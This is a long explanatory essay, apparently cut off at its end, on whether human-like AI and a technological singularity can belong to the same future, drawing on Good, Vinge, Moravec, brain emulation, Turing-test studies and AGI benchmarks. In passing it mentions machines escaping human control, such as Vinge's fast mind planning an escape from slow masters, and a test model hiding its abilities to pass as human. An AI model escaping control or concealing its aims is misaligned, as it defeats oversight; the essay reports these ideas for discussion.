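# Can human-like AI and the technological singularity belong to the same future?

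## Where the two pictures come from

Human-like artificial intelligence and the technological singularity are two pictures of a future with thinking machines. Human-like AI is a machine mind that resembles a human one in some specified respect, whether in its behaviour, inner workings, range of abilities or motives. The singularity is a rapid rise to superintelligence (AI far more capable than the most capable human) through machines that design better machines. "Singularity" has several other senses, but most of the debate concerns this one.

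An example of human-like AI would be a software copy of an accountant's brain that keeps her job, habits and friendships, and works alongside biological humans. Writers who expect such digital minds (minds that run on computers) usually expect them to arrive gradually and live among us. An example of a singularity would be a laboratory program that designs a better program, which designs a better one in less time, until after a few months no human can follow what the machines are doing. Both pictures might be true, whether of the same mind, of different minds in the same period, or of successive periods, though people often treat them as alternatives. Their origins bear on whether both can be true, because the people who drew the two pictures borrowed from each other.

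### The intelligence explosion

The idea of the singularity descends from an argument by the statistician Irving John Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned in three steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. The design of machines is an intellectual activity.
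3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that leaves human intelligence far behind.

I. J. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

By definition, an ultraintelligent machine designs machines better than its makers do. The three steps don't show that people can build the first one, or how much each generation would improve on the last. Good addressed the first question with a guess about costs. In a British television appearance in 1962, B. V. Bowden had called it pointless to build a machine only as intelligent as a person, because having children is an easier way to produce a human brain. Good accepted that a machine of ordinary attainments would be uneconomical, but he thought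 it fairly probable that anyone able to build one could build an ultraintelligent one for double the money. On that view, builders would have strong reason to move quickly beyond human-level AI, meaning AI at least as capable as an average human.

Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist before the end of the twentieth century. That forecast failed, but his description of the machine has aged better. It would contain a vast artificial neural network, handle ordinary language with ease, and learn from positive and negative reinforcement, so that teaching it would resemble teaching a child. He estimated that a more literal imitation, a simulation of every neuron in a brain, might cost a hundred billion dollars at ten dollars per artificial neuron, but he doubted that anyone would spend more than a small fraction of that. He wrote that people would probably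 build the first ultraintelligent machine in their own image, but that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, and he declined to guess on what principles. The earliest version of the singularity thus starts with a human-like machine but does not assume that later machines will be human-like.

According to *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the term "singularity" in a 1983 article and popularized it ten years later with a paper for a NASA symposium. That paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), contains the best-known prediction of when the singularity would happen. Vinge wrote that "within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence", and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He added that he would be surprised if the event came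 before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023, but 2030 has not yet passed.

Vinge named four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that are "awake", large networks that wake up together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He based his date largely on the steady growth of computer hardware, on which three of the four depend. He reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop thought hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, but a minority suspected that a single neuron computes far more than people generally believe. If the minority was right, he wrote, the computers of the day might fall short of the brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude (a factor of ten billion), and the singularity might never come.

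Vinge disagreed with Good about docility. He thought a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also expected the change to be abrupt, perhaps surprising even the researchers who set it off. A new era would be under way a month or two later, or even a day or two. Still, he thought plenty of niches would remain for machines of human ability, some of them working as parts of larger minds. Some might be "very human-like", but so devoted to their one task that in our time they would be put in a mental hospital. So the essay that did most to spread the word "singularity" already includes human-like AI, in a subordinate position.

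### Minds copied from brains

The idea of moving a human mind into a machine is older than the computer. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) trace it to the scientist J. D. Bernal, who in 1929 imagined people replacing their brain cells with synthetic parts until the brain no longer needed to stay in one place. They credit Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, with the first popular account of a technical procedure for doing it.

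Moravec (1988), in *Mind Children*, described a world that people would share with artificial offspring, and one of his two ways of getting there was to build minds. He compared the circuits of the human retina with computer-vision programs that do a similar job, estimated that a billion calculations a second would match the retina, and scaled this up to about ten trillion a second for the whole brain. According to Blair's summary of the book in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, he compared such an estimate with the historical growth of computing power and expected machines to equal people by 2040. In a later essay, *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec estimated that the personal computers of 1999 matched insect nervous systems and had about a millionth of the power of a human brain. He proposed developing robot intelligence step by step as computer power grew, in a faster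 parallel to the evolution of animal minds. This is a very pure form of the gradual picture, with useful robots at every stage and no sudden break.

The other way was to copy minds, which people now usually call uploading. *Uploading by the Moravec Procedure* describes the steps. A robot surgeon, with a hand that branches into billions of microscopic fingers, opens the skull of a patient who stays awake. Sensors on the fingertips record the activity of the exposed brain cells. A computer finds the pattern in this activity and builds a simulation that reproduces it. The surgeon then removes those cells and connects the tissue underneath to the simulation. The procedure continues layer by layer until the skull is empty and the simulation has taken over entirely.

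Sandberg and Bostrom, both then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, turned this kind of thought experiment into a list of engineering requirements. Their roadmap, which grew out of a two-day workshop in 2007, is about brain emulation, which means simulating a particular brain in enough detail that the simulation behaves as that brain would. They judged replacement in a living patient too complex to come first and saw poor prospects for any scan that leaves the brain intact, so the roadmap deals mostly with brains that technicians would preserve, slice and image.

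An emulation would need a scan, a model and a computer. The scan would have to cover the entire brain in enough detail to show the thinnest nerve fibres and the junctions (synapses) between cells. The consensus at the workshop was that this requires a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Software would turn the images into a model by tracing each cell, identifying its type and synapses, and estimating the values that go into equations for how it responds to signals. The computer would then have to run all those equations together, along with a simulated body and surroundings. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that the computer would need to perform about 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second if fairly simple model neurons suffice, 10<sup>22</sup> if the electrical behaviour of each part of a neuron matters, and 10<sup>25</sup> if its chemistry matters too.

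They argued that emulating a brain would require knowing only its parts and the local rules by which those parts affect each other, not how the whole brain produces thought. They acknowledge a large assumption, that at some level of detail the finer events underneath either make no difference or can be summarized simply. If the brain has no such level, emulation is infeasible. Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, thinks uploading is possible but points to what early brain simulations left out, such as the receptors on which drugs and alcohol act, and the glial cells that surround neurons and seem to matter for cognition. He expects that early uploads won't behave quite right.

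The roadmap's best-known conclusion is that full human emulations should be possible before mid-century if electrical models are enough, but the dates behind it depend heavily on budget and the pace of computing. Sandberg and Bostrom project that a million dollars would buy enough computing power in 2033 if supercomputer trends continue, but not until 2068 at the pace of ordinary computers. With a billion dollars, the later date would be about 2049. These dates are for computing alone and assume that scanning and modelling are ready in time. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) later ran a simulation that included funding, scanning and neuroscience, and found a significant chance of success before 2064, provided that emulation is feasible at all.

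Machine learning, the method behind nearly all current AI, starts from data instead of a brain. Engineers give a program a very large number of adjustable values, feed it examples, measure how far its answers are from the ones they want, and use an algorithm to adjust each value slightly to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the program can continue a sentence or recognise a face. Many of these programs are artificial neural networks, whose units loosely imitate nerve cells, but engineers don't copy the connections from anyone's brain. Whatever a trained program shares with people comes from the material they produced and the behaviour its makers rewarded, whereas an emulation would have the memories and temperament of a particular person. Good's ultraintelligent machine, with artificial synapses that grow stronger through use, was much closer to machine learning than to emulation.

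### How the two became entangled

Moravec believed in both futures. In *Dualism Through Reductionism* he describes the robot brain surgeon again and explains why he wants one. He finds it an annoying certainty that superintelligent machines will overtake us in every area, and he sees uploading as a way for people to keep up. This plan makes little sense unless copied human minds and superintelligence exist at the same time. Vinge also borrowed from Moravec, basing his date on the hardware trend in *Mind Children*.

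Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, did most to join the two pictures in the public mind. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* puts human-level AI, uploading and the singularity on one timeline, with the singularity in 2045. Chalmers gives Kurzweil's date for human-level AI as 2030 and notes that it rests on an estimate of when engineers will be able to emulate an entire human brain. Chalmers's impression is that most neuroscientists find this estimate too optimistic. Kurzweil takes his date for human-level AI from research on copying brains, and the idea of a singularity from the tradition of Good and Vinge. A reader of the book could easily conclude that human-like AI and the singularity are a single event.

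Naam, a science-fiction writer who has taught at Singularity University, objects to this. He recalls that a decade before he wrote, people who spoke of the singularity mostly meant runaway self-improvement, in which each machine builds a smarter one in less time. Since then the talk had shifted to "the creation of digital minds, period", and he traces much of the change to Kurzweil. Naam treats these as two different events. He thinks runaway self-improvement almost certainly will not happen, because designing intelligence probably gets harder too fast for each machine to keep up the pace. He considers digital minds entirely possible, though difficult, and would call their arrival a big deal but not a singularity. He thinks even the first smarter-than-human mind might simply get good job offers, and would be no match for the many thousands of people whose work went into it.

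His history of the word rests on his own recollection, and Good and Moravec mixed the two ideas well before Kurzweil did. But the distinction does not depend on the history. Someone can believe in digital minds and reject the runaway, as Naam does, or expect a runaway among machines that do not resemble humans.

Naam also wrote that very little work on strong AI was under way, for lack of incentive. At the time, he could call Google Search the most successful AI in the world. By late 2026, his claim about strong AI work is out of date. OpenAI (September 2026), in *Research acceleration*, aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic (September 2026), in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February, though Anthropic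 used its own models to make the ratings.

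## What makes a machine mind human-like

Claude's share of Anthropic's research measures how much human work a machine can do, not how much the machine resembles a human. There are at least four kinds of resemblance, and a machine can have one without the others.

A machine is human-like in behaviour if someone who sees only its outputs would take them for a person's. This depends on the setting, since a program might pass for human in a text chat and fail on the telephone. A machine is human-like in its inner workings if the processes behind its behaviour match those in a human brain at some level of detail, such as single nerve cells or the steps in a line of reasoning. Its range of abilities is human-like if it is good and bad at roughly the same things as people. Its motives are human-like if it pursues the sorts of things people do (company, comfort, status, the welfare of their children)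 in roughly the same balance.

A machine's range is easy to confuse with its level. On a chart with one bar for each of its abilities, the height of the bars shows its level, and their relative heights show its range. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) propose such a chart for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for AI with broad, human-level ability. The chart covers ten mental faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition, and ranks a system on each against a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. A machine above the median on all ten would do at least as well as half of those people on each faculty, but its chart could still be very uneven, and it could use methods no brain uses. Burnell and colleagues deliberately measure what a system can do and not how it does it.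 They leave its tendencies, such as its willingness to take risks, for separate study.

Two people could agree that a machine is human-like in all four respects and still disagree about whether it is conscious, meaning that it has experiences at all. Chalmers believes that a system with our outputs and our internal computational structure would also have the important inner aspects of a mind. He notes that John Searle and Ned Block argue that even a brain emulation might lack a mind. He sets the dispute aside by defining intelligence purely by behaviour, because machines with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests language models for "awareness", meaning the ability to represent and use information about something, and offers it as a practical proxy for consciousness. The main reason given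 is that many researchers consider awareness a prerequisite for consciousness, but a system that meets a prerequisite may still not be conscious. Whether a machine is conscious matters mainly for the moral claims of digital minds.

### Five test cases

| Case | Behaviour | Inner workings | Range of abilities | Motives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful brain emulation | Yes | Yes, down to the level simulated | Yes | Yes |
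| The same emulation, 1,000 times faster | Only if it delays its replies | Yes | Yes, apart from speed | Yes, at first |
| Chess engine | No | No | No | No |
| Company | In single letters and calls | In its staff, not as a whole | Wider than any person's | Partly |
| Current language model | Yes, in short text chats | Unproven | No | Unsettled |

A faithful emulation is human-like in every respect almost by definition, because it has to behave as its original would. The technology writer Kevin Kelly doubts that anyone can build one in silicon. In a 2017 essay, he argues that different computers can run the same computation only if they have unlimited memory and time. Real computers have neither, so he concludes that machines made of very different materials won't be equivalent in real time, and that only something close to wet human tissue will produce very human-like thought. He adds that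 we think with our whole bodies, including the gut's nervous system.

The argument about time shows that an emulation on poor hardware would be slow. It doesn't show that the emulation would think differently, as long as its simulated surroundings slowed down with it. The argument about the body is better, though Sandberg and Bostrom's requirements already include a simulated body. How detailed that body would have to be is an open question.

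If the same emulation ran 1,000 times faster, it would go through the same steps but experience a five-minute conversation as about three and a half days. It could pass for human by waiting before each reply, but its output over a year would still show that it wasn't, because it would have had a thousand years of experienced time to produce it. Chalmers does not count extra speed as extra intelligence, and Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of their ten faculties, while other researchers treat it as a separate ability. On any of these views, the fast emulation would start with its original's character. Nobody has lived for a thousand years, so nobody knows whether a person's motives would last through one calendar year at that speed.

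A chess engine beats every human player but doesn't resemble a human in any of the four respects. It calculates enormous numbers of continuations and chooses the move with the best score. An onlooker might mistake one of its moves for a grandmaster's, but the engine can't explain the move, lose interest in the game or do anything except play chess.

A company is a useful test of whether human parts make a human-like whole. Its letters read like a person's because a person wrote them. But the company as a whole can negotiate in forty cities at once and outlive all its founders. Its decisions come from budgets, votes and memos, which have no obvious counterpart in a brain, and it may pursue profit in ways that few of its employees would choose in their private lives. A large system of human-like digital minds could likewise, as a whole, be quite unlike a human.

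### Language models in conversation

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then says which is the person. Jones and Bergen ran this test for *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), with 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. Each participant judged four rounds and could also serve as the person being questioned. In each round, the judge questioned a person and an AI side by side on a split screen for five minutes. The researchers delayed the AI's messages by roughly the time a person would need to read, think and type, because instant answers would have given it away. They analysed 1,023 rounds with a median length of eight messages.

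In a Turing test, two language models played with and without instructions to act as a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang and knows little about the world. When the models played this character, judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73 per cent of its games and Meta's Llama 3.1 in 56 per cent. Without the character, the figures were 36 and 38 per cent. Judges picked ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, in 23 per cent of its games, so they could usually recognise a weak imitation.

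If a machine were indistinguishable from the human witnesses, judges would pick it as the human in half its games. They picked GPT-4.5 in 73 per cent, which means they noticed some difference between it and real people but took that difference for a sign of humanity. Jones and Bergen found that 61 per cent of games included small talk, while 12 per cent included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. Judges did best when they made strange remarks or told the witness to ignore its instructions. A witness's lack of knowledge was one of the more reliable signs of a real person. A model therefore had to hide some of its abilities to pass, and Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness and not intelligence directly.

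The result applies to five-minute typed conversations with untrained judges. In the gradual scenario, digital minds would work beside people for years, giving their colleagues many more chances to notice a difference.

### Do they work like us inside?

Similar behaviour might be a clue to similar workings. The best-known attempt to use this clue is Centaur, a language model that predicts what people choose in psychology experiments. In *Centaur* (2024), later published in *Nature*, Binz, Akata and colleagues further trained Llama 3.1 on Psych-101, a text dataset of more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than existing psychological models did. After the extra training, its internal activity also corresponded more closely to human brain activity.

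Critics accept the predictions but not the conclusion that Centaur is a model of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes it as a step towards a unified model of behaviour "*sans* cognition", because it proposes no mechanism for human thought. The same method could in principle fit data from any source, human or not. If so, a good fit to human choices is little evidence of how people make them. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that a test of outputs alone cannot distinguish a thinking system from an unthinking one with the same outputs. On this criticism, Centaur's makers simply assume functionalism, the view that something is a mind because of the roles its states play, whatever it is made of. But even a functionalist would want to know whether Centaur's internal states play the same roles as a person's, and correct predictions don't establish that. The match with brain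 activity is more relevant, since it concerns the inside of the network, but two systems can have corresponding activity and use it differently.

Mistakes are better evidence than average scores of whether a machine thinks like a human, because two different mechanisms can easily reach the same right answer but are less likely to go wrong in the same way. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 openly available language models text versions of 13 tasks from human psychology. One was the n-back task, which involves responding when the current item in a series matches the one a set number of places back, such as two. Some items are lures, which match an item at a nearby but wrong position. Like people, the models responded to lures more often than to the control items. But they also responded far more often than people to ordinary items that matched nothing relevant. Most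 models' stated confidence was worse than people's at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. When asked to place bets, most models chose the same wager every time, including some that sorted the items accurately. Larger models were not consistently closer to humans.

Hou and colleagues did not study the models' internal workings, so different errors could still come from a similar mechanism with different limits. Even so, their findings weaken the case for inferring human-like thought from a human-like effect. The makers of a brain emulation would have little need for that inference, because they would have copied the brain's parts and could compare the emulation with the brain directly.

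### An uneven profile of abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It divides these abilities into ten areas, following a theory that psychologists developed from about a century of data on human mental tests. Each area counts for 10 per cent of the total score. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 per cent.

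GPT-5 scored the full ten points for mathematics and for reading and writing, nine for general knowledge and seven for reasoning about new problems. It scored six for hearing, four each for vision, working memory and the retrieval of stored knowledge, and three for speed. Both GPT-5 and GPT-4 scored zero for long-term memory storage, which means learning from new experiences and keeping what was learned. The total score more than doubled in two years, but the gap between the best and worst abilities grew from eight points to ten, so the range of abilities did not become more human.

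Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead. A system that scored 90 per cent overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. Users partly get round this by putting everything relevant into the model's working memory at the start of each task, but that is expensive and does not scale to work that builds up over weeks. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the plain average because it lets strength in one ability make up for failure in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 a total of zero.

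These scores are now old, and in August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their website. Newer work on other abilities also shows uneven results. Li and colleagues tested 18 language models on 15 functions, from guessing what one character thinks another believes to knowing the limits of one's own knowledge. They also gave 153 of the questions to 36 people. The best model scored 66.8 out of 100, against averages of 66.7 for engineers, 65.8 for doctoral students and 62.7 for high-school students. The median model scored only 57.9, and most models were markedly worse than people at monitoring their own thinking and at self-awareness. With only 12 people in each group, the best model's 0.1-point lead over the engineers means little, and the newest models in the comparison date from 2025. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd discusses a later model, Claude Opus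 4.6, and describes the AI of 2026 as superhuman in some ways and subhuman in others.

### Motives, or a character with motives

It's hard to find out whether a language model has human-like motives, because it learned to write from people who have them. It can produce the words of a jealous or ambitious person whether or not anything like jealousy or ambition affects what it does. On one view, the first stage of training teaches a model to imitate many characters, and later training settles it into one of them, the helpful assistant. The assistant would then have motives in roughly the way a character in a play has them. To predict the machine's behavior, we would need to know whether the character's motives also govern what the machine does when the stakes are real.

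A machine's manner can be a poor guide to its aim, as a small example from the Turing test shows. Jones and Bergen instructed GPT-4.5 to convince the judge that it was human, but they also told it to play a character who doesn't try very hard to convince anyone. The judges therefore met what seemed to be a teenager who didn't much care what they thought, and this indifference served its goal of convincing them.

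Questionnaires have the same weakness, since they record what a model writes about itself. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) reports models' scores on 20 dimensions from a battery of psychological questionnaires. The models had different profiles, but their answers also shifted with the language of the questions. Some human respondents probably vary in this way too, but a trait that changes with the language of the question is weak evidence of a settled motive.

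Li and colleagues check for a stable self-image by asking a model the same personal question ten times, for example about its favourite ice cream flavour. They calculate the fraction of replies that gave each answer, then add up the squares of those fractions. A model that always names the same flavour scores 1, and one that divides its replies equally between two flavours scores 0.5. A high score would be evidence that the model has a consistent character, but not that it wants ice cream, since it cannot eat.

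A better test would take a motive from a model's description of itself and check whether the model acts on it when doing so interferes with its assigned task. Researchers would repeat the test under different instructions and in different languages. The motives of language models will remain an open question until there are such results for many motives. An emulation would start with the motives of a known person, and people who knew that person could say whether the emulation still had them.

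### Whether "smarter than humans" means anything

Kelly has a more general objection, which applies to the singularity as much as to human-like AI. He thinks intelligence is a bundle of many kinds of thinking, not a single quantity, and that human intelligence is one unusual bundle among millions. If intelligence were a single quantity, zoologists could rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by it, but no one has found such a ranking. A squirrel remembers where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but is dim in other ways. Kelly also holds that designers always face trade-offs, so no mind can be the best at everything. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept, and expects AI to produce a great variety of alien minds instead of one superior to ours.

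Chalmers had answered this kind of objection seven years earlier. He restates the argument for an intelligence explosion without the word "intelligence", using only particular capacities that one can compare between systems. The new version needs three assumptions:

1. Some capacity G amplifies itself, which means that an increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G.
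2. People can create systems with more of G than people have.
3. Some other capacity H, which we care about, rises with G, so that a large enough increase in G always produces a certain small increase in H.

If nothing intervenes, capacity G grows explosively and capacity H grows with it. Chalmers gives programming ability as an example of G and a specific kind of reasoning as an example of H. His argument doesn't require ranking whole minds. Kelly himself calls a pocket calculator a genius at maths, so he accepts comparisons between particular capacities.

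His claim about trade-offs threatens the argument more than his claim about scales does. If every gain in programming weakened other abilities, the third assumption would fail and the explosion would stay within programming. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, provides some evidence on this. (His G is a general factor in test scores, not Chalmers's self-amplifying capacity.) He took the scores of 19 language models on the same five tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and science, and found the single weighted combination that best captures the differences between models. It accounted for 90 per cent of the variation, compared with typically 40 to 60 per cent for human mental tests. Models that did better on one test generally did better on the others too.

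Krakauer gives reasons for caution about the figure. Later models are better than earlier ones at nearly everything, which raises the figure, and the models learned from much the same text. On four of the tests, the figure fell from 92 per cent for models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64 per cent for those after September 2024, when models specialised in reasoning arrived. The drop might be the start of the trade-offs Kelly expects, but the later figure comes from only four models. None of the five tests measures how well a model stores new memories, so a strong general factor is compatible with GPT-5's score of zero for that ability.

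Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into one index. The leading models' scores on it rose from 126 in March 2023 to 162 in June 2026. A single number like this can be useful for ranking language models, but a higher score doesn't show that a model is closer to a human mind, or better than one in every way.

Kelly's objection therefore counts against saying loosely that machines will be smarter than us. It doesn't refute the argument for an intelligence explosion, but it does change what the explosion might produce. Chalmers finds it more plausible that the capacity to do science would increase along with a self-amplifying capacity than that the capacity to be happy would. The result could be a machine that is far better than any person at science and engineering but no better than a person at much else.

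## What would count as a singularity

Whether a machine like that would bring about a singularity depends on what "singularity" means. Writers have used the word in at least five senses, and human-like AI fits some of them better than others.

### Five senses of the word

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted views of the singularity into three schools: accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. He identified a core claim and a strong claim for each. He thought the core claims support each other but the strong claims tend to contradict each other, and he found it annoying when people mixed the three schools together.

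Kurzweil is the best-known member of the accelerating-change school. Its core claim is that technology helps people make better technology, so change keeps speeding up. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth, usually exponential curves that people can use to predict when a given technology will arrive. According to *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), Kurzweil tracks the number of computations per second that a fixed sum of money buys. If this number doubles at regular intervals, its curve has no special point. Whatever year the graph ends, the most recent stretch looks steep and the earlier ones look flat. To date the singularity, Kurzweil has to add a threshold, such as the computing power of a human brain.

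Vinge belongs to the event-horizon school. An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole. No light escapes from inside it, so nobody outside can see what happens there. The school's core claim is that minds smarter than ours will make the future far stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because only someone as smart as those minds could know what they would do. Yudkowsky's example is that you could know where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would move only if you played at its level. Vinge thought science-fiction writers had noticed the problem first, when their most careful extrapolations ran into "an opaque wall across the future". But he doesn't apply the strong claim strictly, since he goes on to guess what kinds of machines might exist beyond the wall.

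Vinge also notes that in the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of an approaching "essential singularity" beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Vinge thinks von Neumann had ordinary technical progress in mind. Vinge himself considers superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity, and says that without it people would only get a "glut of technical riches" that they never properly absorbed.

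The third school expects Good's intelligence explosion, and Yudkowsky counts himself among its advocates. Its core claim is that Good's reasoning applies to any technology that improves on human intelligence, including links between brains and computers. Its strong claim is that the resulting feedback loop would resemble a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement setting off, on average, more than one further improvement of about the same size. If the average were 0.9, one improvement would lead to about nine more before the process stopped. Above 1, the process would continue until it reached physical limits. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes explosions by whether the machines have to improve only software, software and chip designs, or chip production as well. New software takes the least time, and new chip factories take the most.

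A forecaster who describes 2099 by extending the historical trend in computer chips past the first smarter-than-human AI contradicts the strong claims of both other schools. If the horizon is absolute, no one can predict what lies beyond it. If there is an intelligence explosion, progress will stop following the old trend, because its pace will no longer depend on the speed of human neurons.

Yudkowsky's list doesn't separately name two other senses of "singularity". One is the speed explosion, in which design cycles keep getting shorter because the designers run on the ever-faster hardware they design. The other, from the economist Robin Hanson, is a jump in the growth rate of the world economy, comparable to the jumps that followed the adoption of farming and of industry. Such a jump doesn't require any single mind to be smarter than a person. This sense is also the easiest to check, because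 governments already publish figures for economic output.

Chalmers distinguishes three senses of "singularity" by strength. In the loose sense, ever-faster technological change has unpredictable consequences. The moderate sense, which he considers the core one, is Good's intelligence explosion. In the strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity.

Eden tries to unite the careful accounts in one formula that combines acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. This formula obscures disagreements that matter here. Smooth exponential growth has no discontinuity, and an economy might grow much faster without any superintelligent workers. Eden allows the turning point to last from a few hours to several decades, and human-like minds would have far more time to play a part if it took decades. He also distinguishes a singularity of machine intelligence from one in which people enhance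 their own minds. In the second case, the superhuman minds would begin as human ones, presumably with human motives.

### The speed explosion in numbers

Chalmers quotes a compact version of the speed explosion from a 1996 article by Yudkowsky. Computing speed doubles every two years of the designers' working time. Once machines match human designers, the first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then think twice as fast, so they fit the next two years of work into one calendar year, and the two years after that into six months. The total time is

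2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 4 years.

After n doublings, the designers think 2<sup>n</sup> times as fast as people, and 4 − 4/2<sup>n</sup> years have passed. After three years, they are only four times as fast as at the start. After ten doublings, they are 1,024 times as fast, with about a day and a half of the four years left. After twenty, they are about a million times as fast, with two minutes left.

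The designers would not experience an explosion, because each step would take them two years as they experience time, just as the earlier steps took human engineers two ordinary years. The arithmetic holds even if the designers never become more intelligent and remain human-like. A team of faithful brain emulations could in principle produce the entire series, provided they could bear that much work.

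Chalmers traces the argument to Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, but Solomonoff's equations describe something slightly different. The quantity that reaches infinity there is the size of the community of computer scientists, human and artificial, and no individual has to think faster. Solomonoff calls this size c and sets it at 1 for the human community alone. He calls the computing power that a dollar buys x, also 1 at the start, and the annual spending on artificial researchers R. Spending at R = 1 would buy the equivalent of the entire human community in a year at the starting price. He then makes two assumptions:

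1. The community grows by what the money buys, so dc/dt = Rx.
2. Computing power per dollar improves at a percentage rate proportional to the number of researchers, so d(ln x)/dt = Ac. He chooses A so that x doubles every four years while c stays at 1.

Together these give dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R. Because growth depends on c², each doubling eventually takes about half as long as the one before, and c reaches infinity at a finite date. If growth were proportional to c, the community would grow exponentially but stay finite. With R = 1, c reaches infinity in under five years, with R = 0.1 in about 11, and with R = 0.01 in a little over 21. Spending a hundred times as much brings the date forward by only about 17 years.

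Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that infinities like this one in science usually mean the equations are breaking down. He instead forecast that the community would grow at least a hundredfold during the 11 years. To convey what this might be like, he asked readers to imagine a century of inventions, from relativity and aeroplanes to fusion bombs and large computers, arriving in a single year.

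Physical limits would also stop the speed series. Chalmers notes that relativity and quantum mechanics limit it, and that a finite supply of energy would be enough to end it even without them. Such limits would soon matter. The designers would have about two minutes to complete the twentieth step, including making and installing the new processors. For the fortieth step they would have about a ten-thousandth of a second, in which light travels a little over 30 kilometres, so they could not send the design to a factory farther away than that. In the time available for the sixtieth step, light would travel only about three centimetres.

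Factories would slow the process much earlier. Suppose that each new processor took three months to manufacture, however fast its designers thought. The steps would then last 2.25, 1.25 and 0.75 years and approach three months, so the total time would grow without limit. Ten doublings would take about six and a half years instead of four. Speed would still increase a thousandfold within a decade, but it would never become infinite. Chalmers reasonably concludes that a singularity in the strict sense is out of reach, but that speed and intelligence might still go far beyond human levels, because human brains are unlikely to be close to the limits of what physics allows.

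He also describes a combined explosion, in which each generation is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. If physical limits ended it after twenty generations, speed would have grown about a millionfold and intelligence less than sevenfold, assuming intelligence could be measured on such a scale. On these made-up figures, the last generation would differ from people much more in speed than in intelligence.

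### Faster, more numerous or better

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superhuman thought. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller minds, organised so that together they far outperform any existing mind or group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly cleverer.

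Human-like minds could make up the first two kinds. A faithful emulation of a person that runs 1,000 times faster than the original is a speed superintelligence with a human character. A million emulated engineers in a well-run organisation might be a collective superintelligence, although the organisation as a whole, like a company, need not resemble a person. Speed and numbers are not interchangeable. A thousand copies of a historian could read a thousand archives at once, but only a faster historian could shorten a ten-year chain of thought in which each step depends on the one before.

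Vinge drew part of this distinction in 1993. He called fast thinking "weak superhumanity" and asked readers to imagine being locked in at home by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have more than a century to plan an escape for every hour that passed for the masters. But Vinge doubted that speed alone could produce "strong superhumanity". A dog's mind running very fast might live through a thousand years without reaching any human insight. He thought the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

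The boundary between collective and quality superintelligence is not sharp. In an afterthought to his essay, Solomonoff pointed out that two scientists can communicate only a little of what they think, mostly in words, whereas every part of one large machine could quickly access every other part. He therefore expected a machine with n times a person's processing capacity to do much more than n times the science. If emulated engineers could read each other's thoughts in full detail, it would be hard to say whether they were still a team of human-like minds or had become one mind of a new kind.

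Writers also disagree about whether speed counts towards superintelligence at all. Bostrom considers the fast emulation a superintelligence, but Chalmers does not, because he doesn't count speed as intelligence. He defines superintelligence as a mind at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Whether this human-like mind is superintelligent therefore depends on the definition, even if both writers agree about what it could do.

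### When the two pictures can both be true

Whether human-like AI and a singularity are compatible is really three separate questions:

1. Can one mind be human-like and also be the kind of mind that a singularity requires?
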